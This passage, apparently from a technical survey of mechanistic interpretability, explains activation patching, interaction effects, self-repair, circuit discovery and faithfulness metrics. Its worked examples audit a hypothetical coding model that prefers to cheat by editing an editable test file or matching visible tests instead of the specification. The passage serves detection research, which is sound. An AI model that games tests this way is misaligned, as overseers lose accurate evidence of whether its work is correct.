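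For these heads, the direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect. This isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network, but it follows if a head has the same effect whichever sentence surrounds it (INT = 0). Vig and colleagues needed this no-interaction condition for their decomposition, and they checked it by comparing the noising and denoising effects of every head on every example. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an R² of 0.78, so the condition held approximately on average for these sentences, with noticeable scatter in individual cases.

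### Two ways to produce the same cheating

Now let Y be a coding model's preference for a cheating answer over an honest one. Y is 4 on the clean prompt, where the test file is editable, and 0 on the corrupted prompt, where the file is read-only. Two attention heads, A and B, detect whether the file is editable, and later layers use their outputs in one of two hypothetical ways.

| How the model uses A and B | Y(*a*) | Y(*a′*) | A noised | A denoised | NIE of A | PIE of A | INT of A |
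|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| The model needs both heads | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the first case the heads are redundant. Noising either one alone changes nothing, because the other still signals that the file is editable. An auditor who noises one head at a time will get an NIE of 0 for both and may conclude that neither contributes to cheating. But denoising shows that either head can produce the full preference for cheating by itself. If a developer disables only A, the model will cheat as much as before.

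The two cases are the OR and AND arrangements from the discussion of noising and denoising. INT is negative in the OR case, where the heads are redundant, and positive in the AND case, where they must act together. If each head instead added 2 to the preference independently, both patched runs would score 2, NIE and PIE would both be 2, and INT would be 0.

Noising A and B together removes all 4 points in either case. The individual NIEs do not predict this, so a further term is necessary:

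joint effect of A and B = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

The cross-interaction, xINT, is the change in one head's NIE when the other head is already ablated. The joint effect of the two heads is the sum of their NIEs and xINT. If the heads are redundant, each NIE is 0 and the joint effect is 4 (4 = 0 + 0 + 4), so xINT is positive, while INT is negative. If the heads must act together, each NIE is 4 and the joint effect is still 4 (4 = 4 + 4 − 4), so xINT is negative, while INT is positive.

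### Why transformers have interaction effects

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) argue that interaction effects are built into the way transformers work. An attention head adds its output to the residual stream. What earlier layers wrote to the stream and the outputs of other heads in the same layer also reach later layers by a route around that head. The paper calls this route the bypass, and every component in a transformer has one.

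Patching a head changes its contribution and leaves the bypass unchanged. The later layers compute a nonlinear function of the sum of the two, so the effect of changing one can depend on the value of the other. The PIE measures the head's effect while the bypass stays at its corrupted value. Noising measures the same change while the bypass stays at its clean value, so the NIE includes any interaction between the head and the bypass.

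They also show what determines the size of INT:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass. H̄ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. These derivatives measure curvature, or how quickly the slope of the score changes. It follows that

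|INT| ≤ (size of δ_M) × (size of δ_B) × (greatest curvature in the region)

Suppose the residual stream is a single number and the score is its square. The stream is 1 in the corrupted run, and switching to the clean prompt adds 2 through the component and 3 through the bypass. The clean score is 6² = 36, the noised score is 4² = 16, the denoised score is 3² = 9, and the corrupted score is 1. The NIE is therefore 36 − 16 = 20, the PIE is 9 − 1 = 8, and INT is 20 − 8 = 12. The formula gives the same value for INT, since the second derivative of the square is 2 and 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

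INT is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, or if their effects on the score are additive. It tends to be small when the prompts are very similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this to explain Vig and colleagues' result for attention heads, since changing "she" to "he" is a small edit.

To see how much this matters in practice, they ranked attention heads by average NIE and by average PIE. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when rankings agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, the task with Mary and John, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names.

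The correlation was also about 0.51 for Greater-Than, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. It was even lower in larger models, falling to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL. At that level, the ranking of heads under noising barely predicts their ranking under denoising.

Some standard benchmarks would not reveal the problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs with a tool called Tracr. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these programs and found that the interaction effect (INT) was effectively zero throughout 99 of them. A method can do well on such models without handling any substantial interaction.

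### Which heads each measure misses

The IOI circuit is a useful test case because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles, partly by ablating groups of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt. The table shows six of the heads. A positive NIE or PIE means the head's clean activation favours the right name, and the head ranked 1 is the most helpful.

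| Head | Type | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

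Head 9.9, which the paper writes as L9H9, has the largest PIE in the model. Its clean output adds 2.575 to the logit difference in a corrupted run, but removing that output from the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. More surprisingly, noising head 9.6, a name mover, slightly improves the model's answer, so it ranks third from last by NIE, next to the two heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

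The PIE fails on a different part of the circuit. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads help the model detect that a name occurs twice. In a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, no name repeats, and denoising one of these heads by itself has almost no effect. The top 26 heads by NIE include all nine, while the top 26 by PIE include only head 5.5.

Using more similar prompts does not solve this. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, INT nearly disappears and the two rankings agree, but ranking by NIE would then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26. Both prompts contain a repeated name, so comparing them cannot reveal which heads detect repetition. Prompts with unrelated names reveal these heads because those prompts produce large interactions.

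The PIE also varies widely across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, its standard deviation is larger than its average. A head that is important on average may do little on a particular prompt, which matters to someone investigating a single suspicious answer.

### Interaction as a warning sign

Neither ranking is right on its own, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend treating INT as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it. A researcher who has already noised a component can calculate INT with only one more patched run, the denoised one. If INT is close to zero, the component has about the same effect in both contexts, but if it is large, the researcher has to specify the context in any claim about the component's importance.

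A positive PIE with a negative INT suggests that something in the clean run makes the component less necessary, as with redundant heads. A PIE near zero with a positive INT suggests that the component needs other components to be active. Head 10.7 fits a third pattern: it harms performance (a negative PIE), but does less harm in the clean run.

These are only indications, because INT measures a component's interaction with its whole context and does not identify which other component it interacts with. Four backup heads that behave like name movers have a negative INT, which would make sense if they duplicated the name movers' work, but ablating all the name movers hardly changes the effect of three of them. Head 10.2, another backup, has an INT of just −0.074, yet its NIE grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated.

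Finding the partner means ablating components in groups. The effect of ablating a group is the sum of the individual NIEs plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form a manageable 10,296 pairs, but more than 10⁴³ subsets, and even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit form about 67 million. Wang and colleagues could find the backup heads because they already had a hypothesis about which heads were name movers and ablated those together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues hope INT can help researchers choose which groups to test, but they don't claim it removes the need to search. They also note that interactions are harder to interpret when functions are spread across many components than in the unusually tidy IOI circuit.

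Their group ablations show that individual scores can understate the joint effect of components. In GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, ablating the layer 1 MLP lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate effects, because the two MLPs' functions partly overlap.

Ablating more components can also do less damage. On the IOI task, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads ablated on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few outliers do not explain the result. The effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. When it is, they help, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards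 the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

### Self-repair

Earlier researchers had encountered the same difficulty in self-repair, where later parts of a model compensate for the ablation of an earlier one, as the IOI backup heads do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout as the cause of the backup heads. Dropout may encourage backups, but models can develop them without it.

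McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's direct effect on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the answer's logit without passing through any later layer. They then ablated one attention layer, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured every layer again. In their examples, the direct effect of a later attention layer increased, while those of the other attention layers barely changed. Some late MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

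Both changes make the ablated layer look less important. For most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggested. McGrath and colleagues had expected it to do at least as much, since it could also disrupt later layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text and in single attention heads. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and repeated the measurements on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated,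 so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Some of this compensation comes from LayerNorm rather than from backup components. Before a transformer computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. An important head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that remains.

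Suppose the right token's logit is 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5. If LayerNorm's smaller divisor then magnifies this by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, and the head appears to have contributed only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair, but they consider this a rough guide because the measurements are so noisy. They suggest holding the divisor fixed during an ablation and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's size the most.

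They also traced some self-repair to individual neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the pair contributes 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons produce much of this effect on any one prompt, but they differ from prompt to prompt. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens.

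Rushing and Nanda are fairly reassuring about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Patching is more likely to miss borderline components, or components whose effect is completely repaired on a narrow set of prompts. Someone testing for a specific exploit will often use such a narrow set.

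INT is related to self-repair, but it compares the effect of one swap on two prompts, while self-repair compares a head's direct contribution with the damage from ablating it on the same prompt. INT also covers components that affect the model's output only through later layers. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. This fits the later IOI measurements, in which those heads have positive INT and noising them does clear damage.

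More recent work suggests that some of this cancelling is part of a model's normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of unmodified text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. In the OLMo models, the pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training continued.

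To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the first layer's contribution up and down, and the second layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer pushed in the direction of the missing contribution, most strongly in the early layers. They caution that this effect may come from a separate self-repair mechanism, and that such an extreme change puts the model in a state it would not normally reach.

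If a layer routinely cancels part of the previous layer's output, ablating that output also removes the cancellation, as with Rushing and Nanda's neurons. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in two model families, one of which was GPT-2. Much of the detailed evidence about patching comes from GPT-2's IOI circuit, which may therefore be a poor guide to how strongly the layers of newer models adjust to a patch.

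## Circuits, faithfulness scores and unstable results

Patching measures the effect of each component or connection, but a list of effects does not by itself explain a behaviour. To claim a circuit, a researcher has to choose which parts to keep, ablate everything else, and show that the remaining parts still produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for the IOI task. Algorithms can now choose the parts, but different algorithms, settings and prompt samples often yield different circuits.

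### From patches to a circuit

Circuit-finding algorithms treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge connects two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Pythia-410M, a small open model with 24 layers of 16 heads, has 80,581 edges in this graph. Any subset of these edges could be the circuit, so there are too many candidates to test them all.

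Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) in 2023. It removes edges greedily:

1. Run the whole model on clean prompts and record its output probabilities.
2. Pick an edge and replace the signal it carries with the signal from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate.
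4. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold, τ, leave that edge corrupted for good. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for every other edge. The edges that still carry clean signals are the circuit.

Small losses add up over tens of thousands of removals. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of about 0.00025 for Pythia-410M. The circuit kept 4.3% of the edges and had a final divergence of 0.29, over a thousand times the threshold. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold in their search changed the size of their circuits by a factor of two or three.

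The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order in which it tests components. In the earlier example, either of two heads, A and B, could produce the full preference for cheating. If ACDC tested A first, it would remove A, because B still produces the preference, and would then have to keep B. Testing B first would leave A in the circuit instead, and neither circuit would show that the model has both heads.

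ACDC is slow because it reruns the model for every edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it uses attribution patching to score all edges at once. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

To reduce the error from relying on the gradient at a single point, a variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages it over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

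edge score = (change in the sender's output) · (average gradient at the receiver's input)

*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) used five points. In the earlier example, where the score is the square of a number that goes from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8 and the plain gradient estimate is 4. Averaging the gradient at 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3 gives 4.4, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives 8.8. More points would bring the estimate closer to 8. The intermediate points are blends of two prompts' word vectors, so they don't correspond to any text the model could receive.

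Other methods search over whole circuits. Some give every edge an adjustable weight and use gradient descent to find a small set of edges that preserves the output. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) used an evolutionary algorithm that generates many candidate circuits at once, penalises large or inaccurate ones, and shifts later candidates towards the best.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

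Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Lasy and colleagues normalise it as

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

Each term is a score such as the logit difference. The circuit's score is measured with everything outside the circuit ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's score, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run.

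Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything that matters. van Breda and Acar ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the model intact, and require the behaviour to disappear:

score of the model without the circuit ≤ δ

Here δ is a small tolerance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the same test necessity. Minimality asks whether the circuit includes anything superfluous. For every component *c* in the circuit, removing it should cause a clear loss:

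score of the full model − score of the circuit without *c* ≥ δ

Suppose a model's preference for cheating depends on three heads, A, B and D. Each head equals 1 when its activation is clean and 0 when it is corrupted, and the preference is 3 × max(A, B) + D. The preference is therefore 4 in the full model and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Circuit | Score of the circuit alone | Faithfulness | Score of the model without it | Smallest loss from removing one head |
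|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 3 |
| A and D | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B and D | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B and D | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No circuit passes all three tests. The two circuits made of D and one other head are faithful and minimal but incomplete, and the circuit with all three heads is faithful and complete but not minimal. If a developer found the circuit of A and D, saw that it was perfectly faithful and disabled it, three quarters of the preference for cheating would remain.

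A circuit can also outperform the model it is meant to explain. Van Breda and Acar studied a transformer that reads a table of numbers and writes a formula that fits them. When the formula required a logarithm, the full model ranked "log" first in 31% of cases, while one of their circuits did so in 66%. That circuit isn't a faithful account of the full model, which usually gets the answer wrong. Ablating the other components presumably removed something that competed with "log".

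Averages can hide this kind of mismatch. If a circuit scores too high on half the prompts and too low on the other half, its average may equal the model's even though it doesn't reproduce the model's score on any prompt.

### What the benchmarks found

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on equal terms across four tasks and five models. Methods based on attribution or mask optimisation were best at finding circuits, and EAP-IG had the best average. A separate track tests whether methods can find where a model represents a particular variable. A supervised method that learns its directions from examples did best on this track, while SAE features did no better than single neurons.

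In the 2025 competition that succeeded MIB, entrants could submit either several circuits of different sizes or importance scores for every component. The organisers measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well. Both strategies reduce the influence of any single noisy measurement, which suggests that noise was a large part of the problem.

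A method that ranks high on the benchmark won't necessarily find a good circuit for another task. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC and EAP-IG circuits of the same size on a copying task. In the four larger Pythia models, the ACDC circuits copied correctly 88% to 96% of the time, and the EAP-IG circuits 2% to 15%. EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so its top edges may not connect to each other. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges as ACDC to reach half of these models' accuracy.

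### When the ablation or the score changes

In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The score varies with what replaces the ablated activations, whether researchers ablate edges or whole components, whether they ablate all token positions, and whether the experiment is noising or denoising. A score of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without these details.

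A study by Lasy and colleagues bears directly on memorised answers. They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages for which GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. They then shortened each prompt until the model generated different text, which located the point where it switches from memorised to new text.

They paired these prompts with similar sentences that the model had not memorised. In one pair, the model continues "Kim Woon-sung (born) is a South Korean fencer" with "who", although the original text has a full stop there. It predicts a full stop after a similar sentence about a sprinter. Patching from the second sentence into the first should show which edges make the memorised token more likely.

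A circuit of 141 edges, 0.43% of the model, reached a faithfulness of 0.95. On other prompts, where the model was already reciting, noising these edges also cut the rate at which it chose the memorised token from 97% to about 13%. But when Lasy and colleagues replaced the ablated activations with zeros or averages, the circuit's faithfulness was poor in both noising and denoising. They conclude that the circuit's effect depends heavily on their carefully matched prompts.

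They also point out that zeros and averages can put the model into states it can't process normally, so the failure doesn't prove the circuit wrong. But it does mean the 0.95 shows only that the 141 edges carry most of the difference between two kinds of sentence, the second of which isn't memorised. Some of the edges may carry only a signal that the sentence is about to end.

Changing the score had an equally large effect. The 141-edge circuit was faithful when the score was the logit difference between the memorised token and the model's own choice. When the score was the memorised token's logit alone, the smallest faithful circuit from the same ranking of edges had 3,769 edges, about 27 times as many. Van Breda and Acar found a smaller effect, with circuits for "log" that had between 47 and 84 components, depending on the ablation and the score. One circuit they selected by the logit of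 "log" almost never ranked "log" first, though it ranked "log" in its top two 96% of the time.

The choice between evaluating edges and evaluating whole components can matter even more. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections the algorithm rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this inflates a circuit's accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, a small core of edges gave about 12% accuracy on the copying task, and keeping all the outgoing connections of the same components raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. A paper that reported only the higher number would make the circuit look nearly perfect, even though most of the connections responsible were not part of it.

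### Random circuits and fresh samples

Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size shows whether any set of that many edges would work as well. Lasy and colleagues' random circuits all had a faithfulness close to zero. Each of the 75 circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did better than all 100 random circuits it was compared with.

This is a weak test, though, because a random 0.43% of a model's edges may not contain any unbroken path from the prompt to the answer. A circuit can therefore beat it without being correct or complete. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turned such comparisons into formal statistical tests. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, that work and related studies show that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

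Resampling the prompts is another test. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. Researchers average each edge's effect over some prompts and then apply a selection rule, so the circuit depends on the prompts and the rule as well as the model. They rarely report how much the circuit would change with a different sample of prompts.

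Suppose an edge has a true average effect of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, and the rule keeps edges whose sample average exceeds 0.08. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05. The edge belongs in the circuit, but about one sample in three would leave it out. If a model has thousands of edges near the threshold, almost every new sample will produce a different circuit.

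Circuits found in real models can vary substantially between samples of the same kind of prompt. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times, each time on a fresh sample. In Pythia-70M, about 70% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, but in Pythia-1.4B only 21% to 27% did. The larger model probably has more interchangeable routes, so small differences between samples determine which ones ACDC keeps.

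### Many circuits for one behaviour

More data would reduce sampling error, but several circuits might still fit the behaviour perfectly. In another 2025 paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions and checked every possible explanation. They found many circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under causal tests. The number of explanations grew quickly with network size.

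A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and has six components. It combines their outputs with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

- component 1 outputs *y*
- components 2 and 3 both output *x*
- components 4 and 5 both output *x* XOR *y*
- component 6 always outputs 0

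The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs *y*. Component 1 alone is a perfect circuit that copies *y*. Components 2 and 4 together are also a perfect circuit, since *x* XOR (*x* XOR *y*) = *y*. This second circuit shares no components with the first and suggests a different account, in which the network mixes *x* into the answer and then removes it. Both circuits give the correct output on every input, so faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either.

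The same network also shows a weakness in the usual minimality test, which removes one component at a time. Components 1, 2 and 3 form a perfect circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But component 1 works perfectly on its own, so the circuit passes the test even though components 2 and 3 are unnecessary.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest, more reassuringly, that circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. In their task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The rule stays the same while the words vary. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common words, added a mixed control condition, and extracted three circuits for each condition in five Pythia models.

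The circuits looked specialised. Those for rare words tended to be larger in the four bigger models, and for each band ACDC selected some edges that it selected for no other band. Someone comparing the diagrams might have concluded that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism.

Testing each circuit on the other bands suggested that the edges special to one band also work for the others. In Pythia-1.4B, adding one band's special edges to the core shared by all conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the other bands. In every model above 70M parameters, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed nearly all of the gap between the core and the full circuits. When the residual stream at the last position was swapped between runs from different bands in those models, the output followed the swapped-in run at least 94%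 of the time.

A method that can't detect real differences would produce the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers to find the answer in the prompt when it began with one cue, and to ignore the rest of the prompt and recite an answer from a memorised table when it began with another. Seven models learned both rules, and direct ablations confirmed that six of those seven used different components for each rule.

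In those six models, the circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their combined edges, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore distinguish looking up an answer from reciting one, at least in four-layer models built for the purpose.

The evidence has some gaps. Each band's special edges helped that band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but the larger models also lost nearly all their accuracy, which left little to measure. Under mean ablation, the benefit to other bands in Pythia-1.4B was only 66% of the benefit to the original band, though the circuits were much weaker there. A replication on subject-verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task, but both tasks are simple, and all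 the models come from one family.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also don't solve the problem in the XOR example. Both of its circuits give the right answer on every input, so testing them on new conditions can't show which account is correct. Their work does show that a difference between two circuit diagrams is weak evidence of two mechanisms. If an auditor extracts one circuit from prompts where a model cheats and another from prompts where it doesn't, the two will almost certainly differ. That difference is informative only if each circuit fails on the other's prompts.

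### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues replace some of these spot checks with mathematical proof. Their method certifies that the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region, such as all the images that differ from a given one by at most 0.01 at each pixel. An ordinary test compares the two outputs only on a sample of inputs.

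To do this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network that outputs both results. A verification program then calculates bounds on how far the results can differ. If it proves that the difference never exceeds the tolerance, the greedy algorithm may remove the component under test. A second kind of certificate, for the ablation, guarantees that the circuit stays close to the network for any values of the omitted components that some input in the region would produce.

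For handwritten digits, circuits found by ordinary sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 19% of cases. The certified circuits did so in every case, by construction, and were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6. Each took about ten minutes to find, compared with a fraction of a second for a sampled circuit. Across four image tasks, circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with zero or mean ablation passed the second kind of test in only 33% to 63% of cases.

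The certificates for the digits allow the right answer's logit to differ by up to 2 between the circuit and the network. The networks are also tiny. The digit network has 31 neurons and about 10,000 parameters, and the largest network has 72 components. Hadad and colleagues certified no language models, and they acknowledge that current verification tools can't handle state-of-the-art networks. It is also unclear which region would be useful for text, since a small change to a word's vector usually doesn't produce another word.

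They also proved that greedy removal leaves no superfluous components if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't guarantee this. For example, adding GPT-2's negative name movers to a circuit lowers its logit difference. Hadad and colleagues' certificates guarantee it, provided that every mixture of activations from different inputs is a state the network could reach.

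### States the model never reaches

Real networks often violate that last condition. Suppose two components, *p* and *q*, have the values 1 and 0 on the clean prompt and 0 and 1 on the corrupted one. A later layer adds 5 × max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) to the logit for cheating. On both prompts, *p* + *q* = 1, so the layer adds nothing. Denoising *p* sets it to 1 in the corrupted run, where *q* is already 1, so the layer adds 5. Each value came from a real run, but if *p* and *q* are never both 1 on a real prompt, the patch has produced an effect that never occurs in the unpatched model.

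Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that common interventions often move a model's internal states away from those it normally produces. They distinguish harmless shifts, which have no effect on later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways or dormant behaviour. They trained interventions with a penalty that keeps the altered states close to natural ones, which makes pernicious shifts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

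In the example, noising *p* has no effect, so the disagreement between noising and denoising would at least show up as a large interaction effect. A researcher can also measure how far the patched activations are from the nearest ones in a large sample of ordinary runs. A circuit that works only with unusual activations provides little evidence about the model's normal behaviour, though unusual activations don't prove there is an error.

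### Finding a fact and changing it

Developers might want a circuit mainly to remove or repair the behaviour it produces. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model helps to edit it. Causal tracing, the noise-based form of patching, had suggested which layers store a fact. If causal tracing were a good guide to editing, changing the weights in those layers should be the best way to replace the fact.

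Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results were almost no help in choosing which MLP layer to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. For one kind, success had some relation to the tracing results, but the layer's position in the model still predicted success far better.

One explanation is that an edit can override the old answer by adding a strong new signal elsewhere, without repairing the original mechanism. Another, compatible with the first, is that the tracing results were unreliable. Zhang and Nanda later found that the peak in the middle layers nearly vanished when they replaced words instead of adding noise.

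Guo and colleagues (2024) report a more favourable result in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, where they edited only the components that look up a fact. Earlier work had identified these components by studying the steps of recall. Compared with edits to components chosen mainly by their effect on the output, these edits held up better when the question took a different form, and further training restored less of the old knowledge. Localisation may therefore help with editing if it identifies a step in the mechanism, and not just a place where patching changes the answer. For reward hacking, an edit that only overrides the usual exploit could leave the mechanism available for another one.

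### What to report with a circuit

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend evaluating individual edges, repeating the extraction, and testing circuits across conditions. Together with the other results, this suggests that researchers who claim to have found a circuit should report:

- the prompts, the score, what replaced the ablated activations, and whether they ablated edges or whole components, with results for at least one other reasonable ablation
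- the score of the circuit alone and the score of the model without it, for individual prompts as well as on average
- how many edges survive when they repeat the extraction on fresh prompts, at least three times, or five for models with a billion parameters or more
- a comparison with random circuits of the same size, preferably ones that connect the prompt to the answer
- for any claim that two behaviours have different mechanisms, how each circuit performs on the other's prompts, and whether the method detects a difference in a case where one is known to exist
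- how far the patched activations are from those in ordinary runs
- for any claim that disabling the circuit removes a behaviour, how often the behaviour still occurs afterwards, including on prompts they did not use to find the circuit

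## Telling an intended computation from a shortcut

Finding a circuit shows which components produce a behaviour, but not whether they carry out the intended computation or a shortcut that gives the same answers. To test this, a researcher can write each possibility as a small causal model, a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from the others. The researcher then finds inputs on which the two causal models disagree, swaps the relevant internal state between runs, and checks which causal model predicts the language model's output.

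### Two accounts of a coding model

Suppose a model completes one-line functions. Each prompt contains a description ("double the number" or "square the number"), one visible test, and the start of the code, "return n *". The right next token is "2" for doubling and "n" for squaring.

On the specification account, the model reads the rule in the description and writes code for it. On the test-matching account, the model ignores the description and works out which rule fits the visible test. The second is a shortcut that works whenever the test and the description agree.

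| Prompt | Description | Visible test | Specification account predicts | Test-matching account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | square | f(3) = 9 | n | n |
| 2 | double | f(3) = 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | double | f(3) = 9 | 2 | n |
| 4 | square | f(3) = 6 | n | 2 |

Prompts 3 and 4 can distinguish between the accounts, but prompts 1 and 2 cannot, however many times the researcher runs them. Reading the model's answers to prompts 3 and 4 is a good start, but those prompts contradict themselves, and the model may handle a contradiction differently from an ordinary request.

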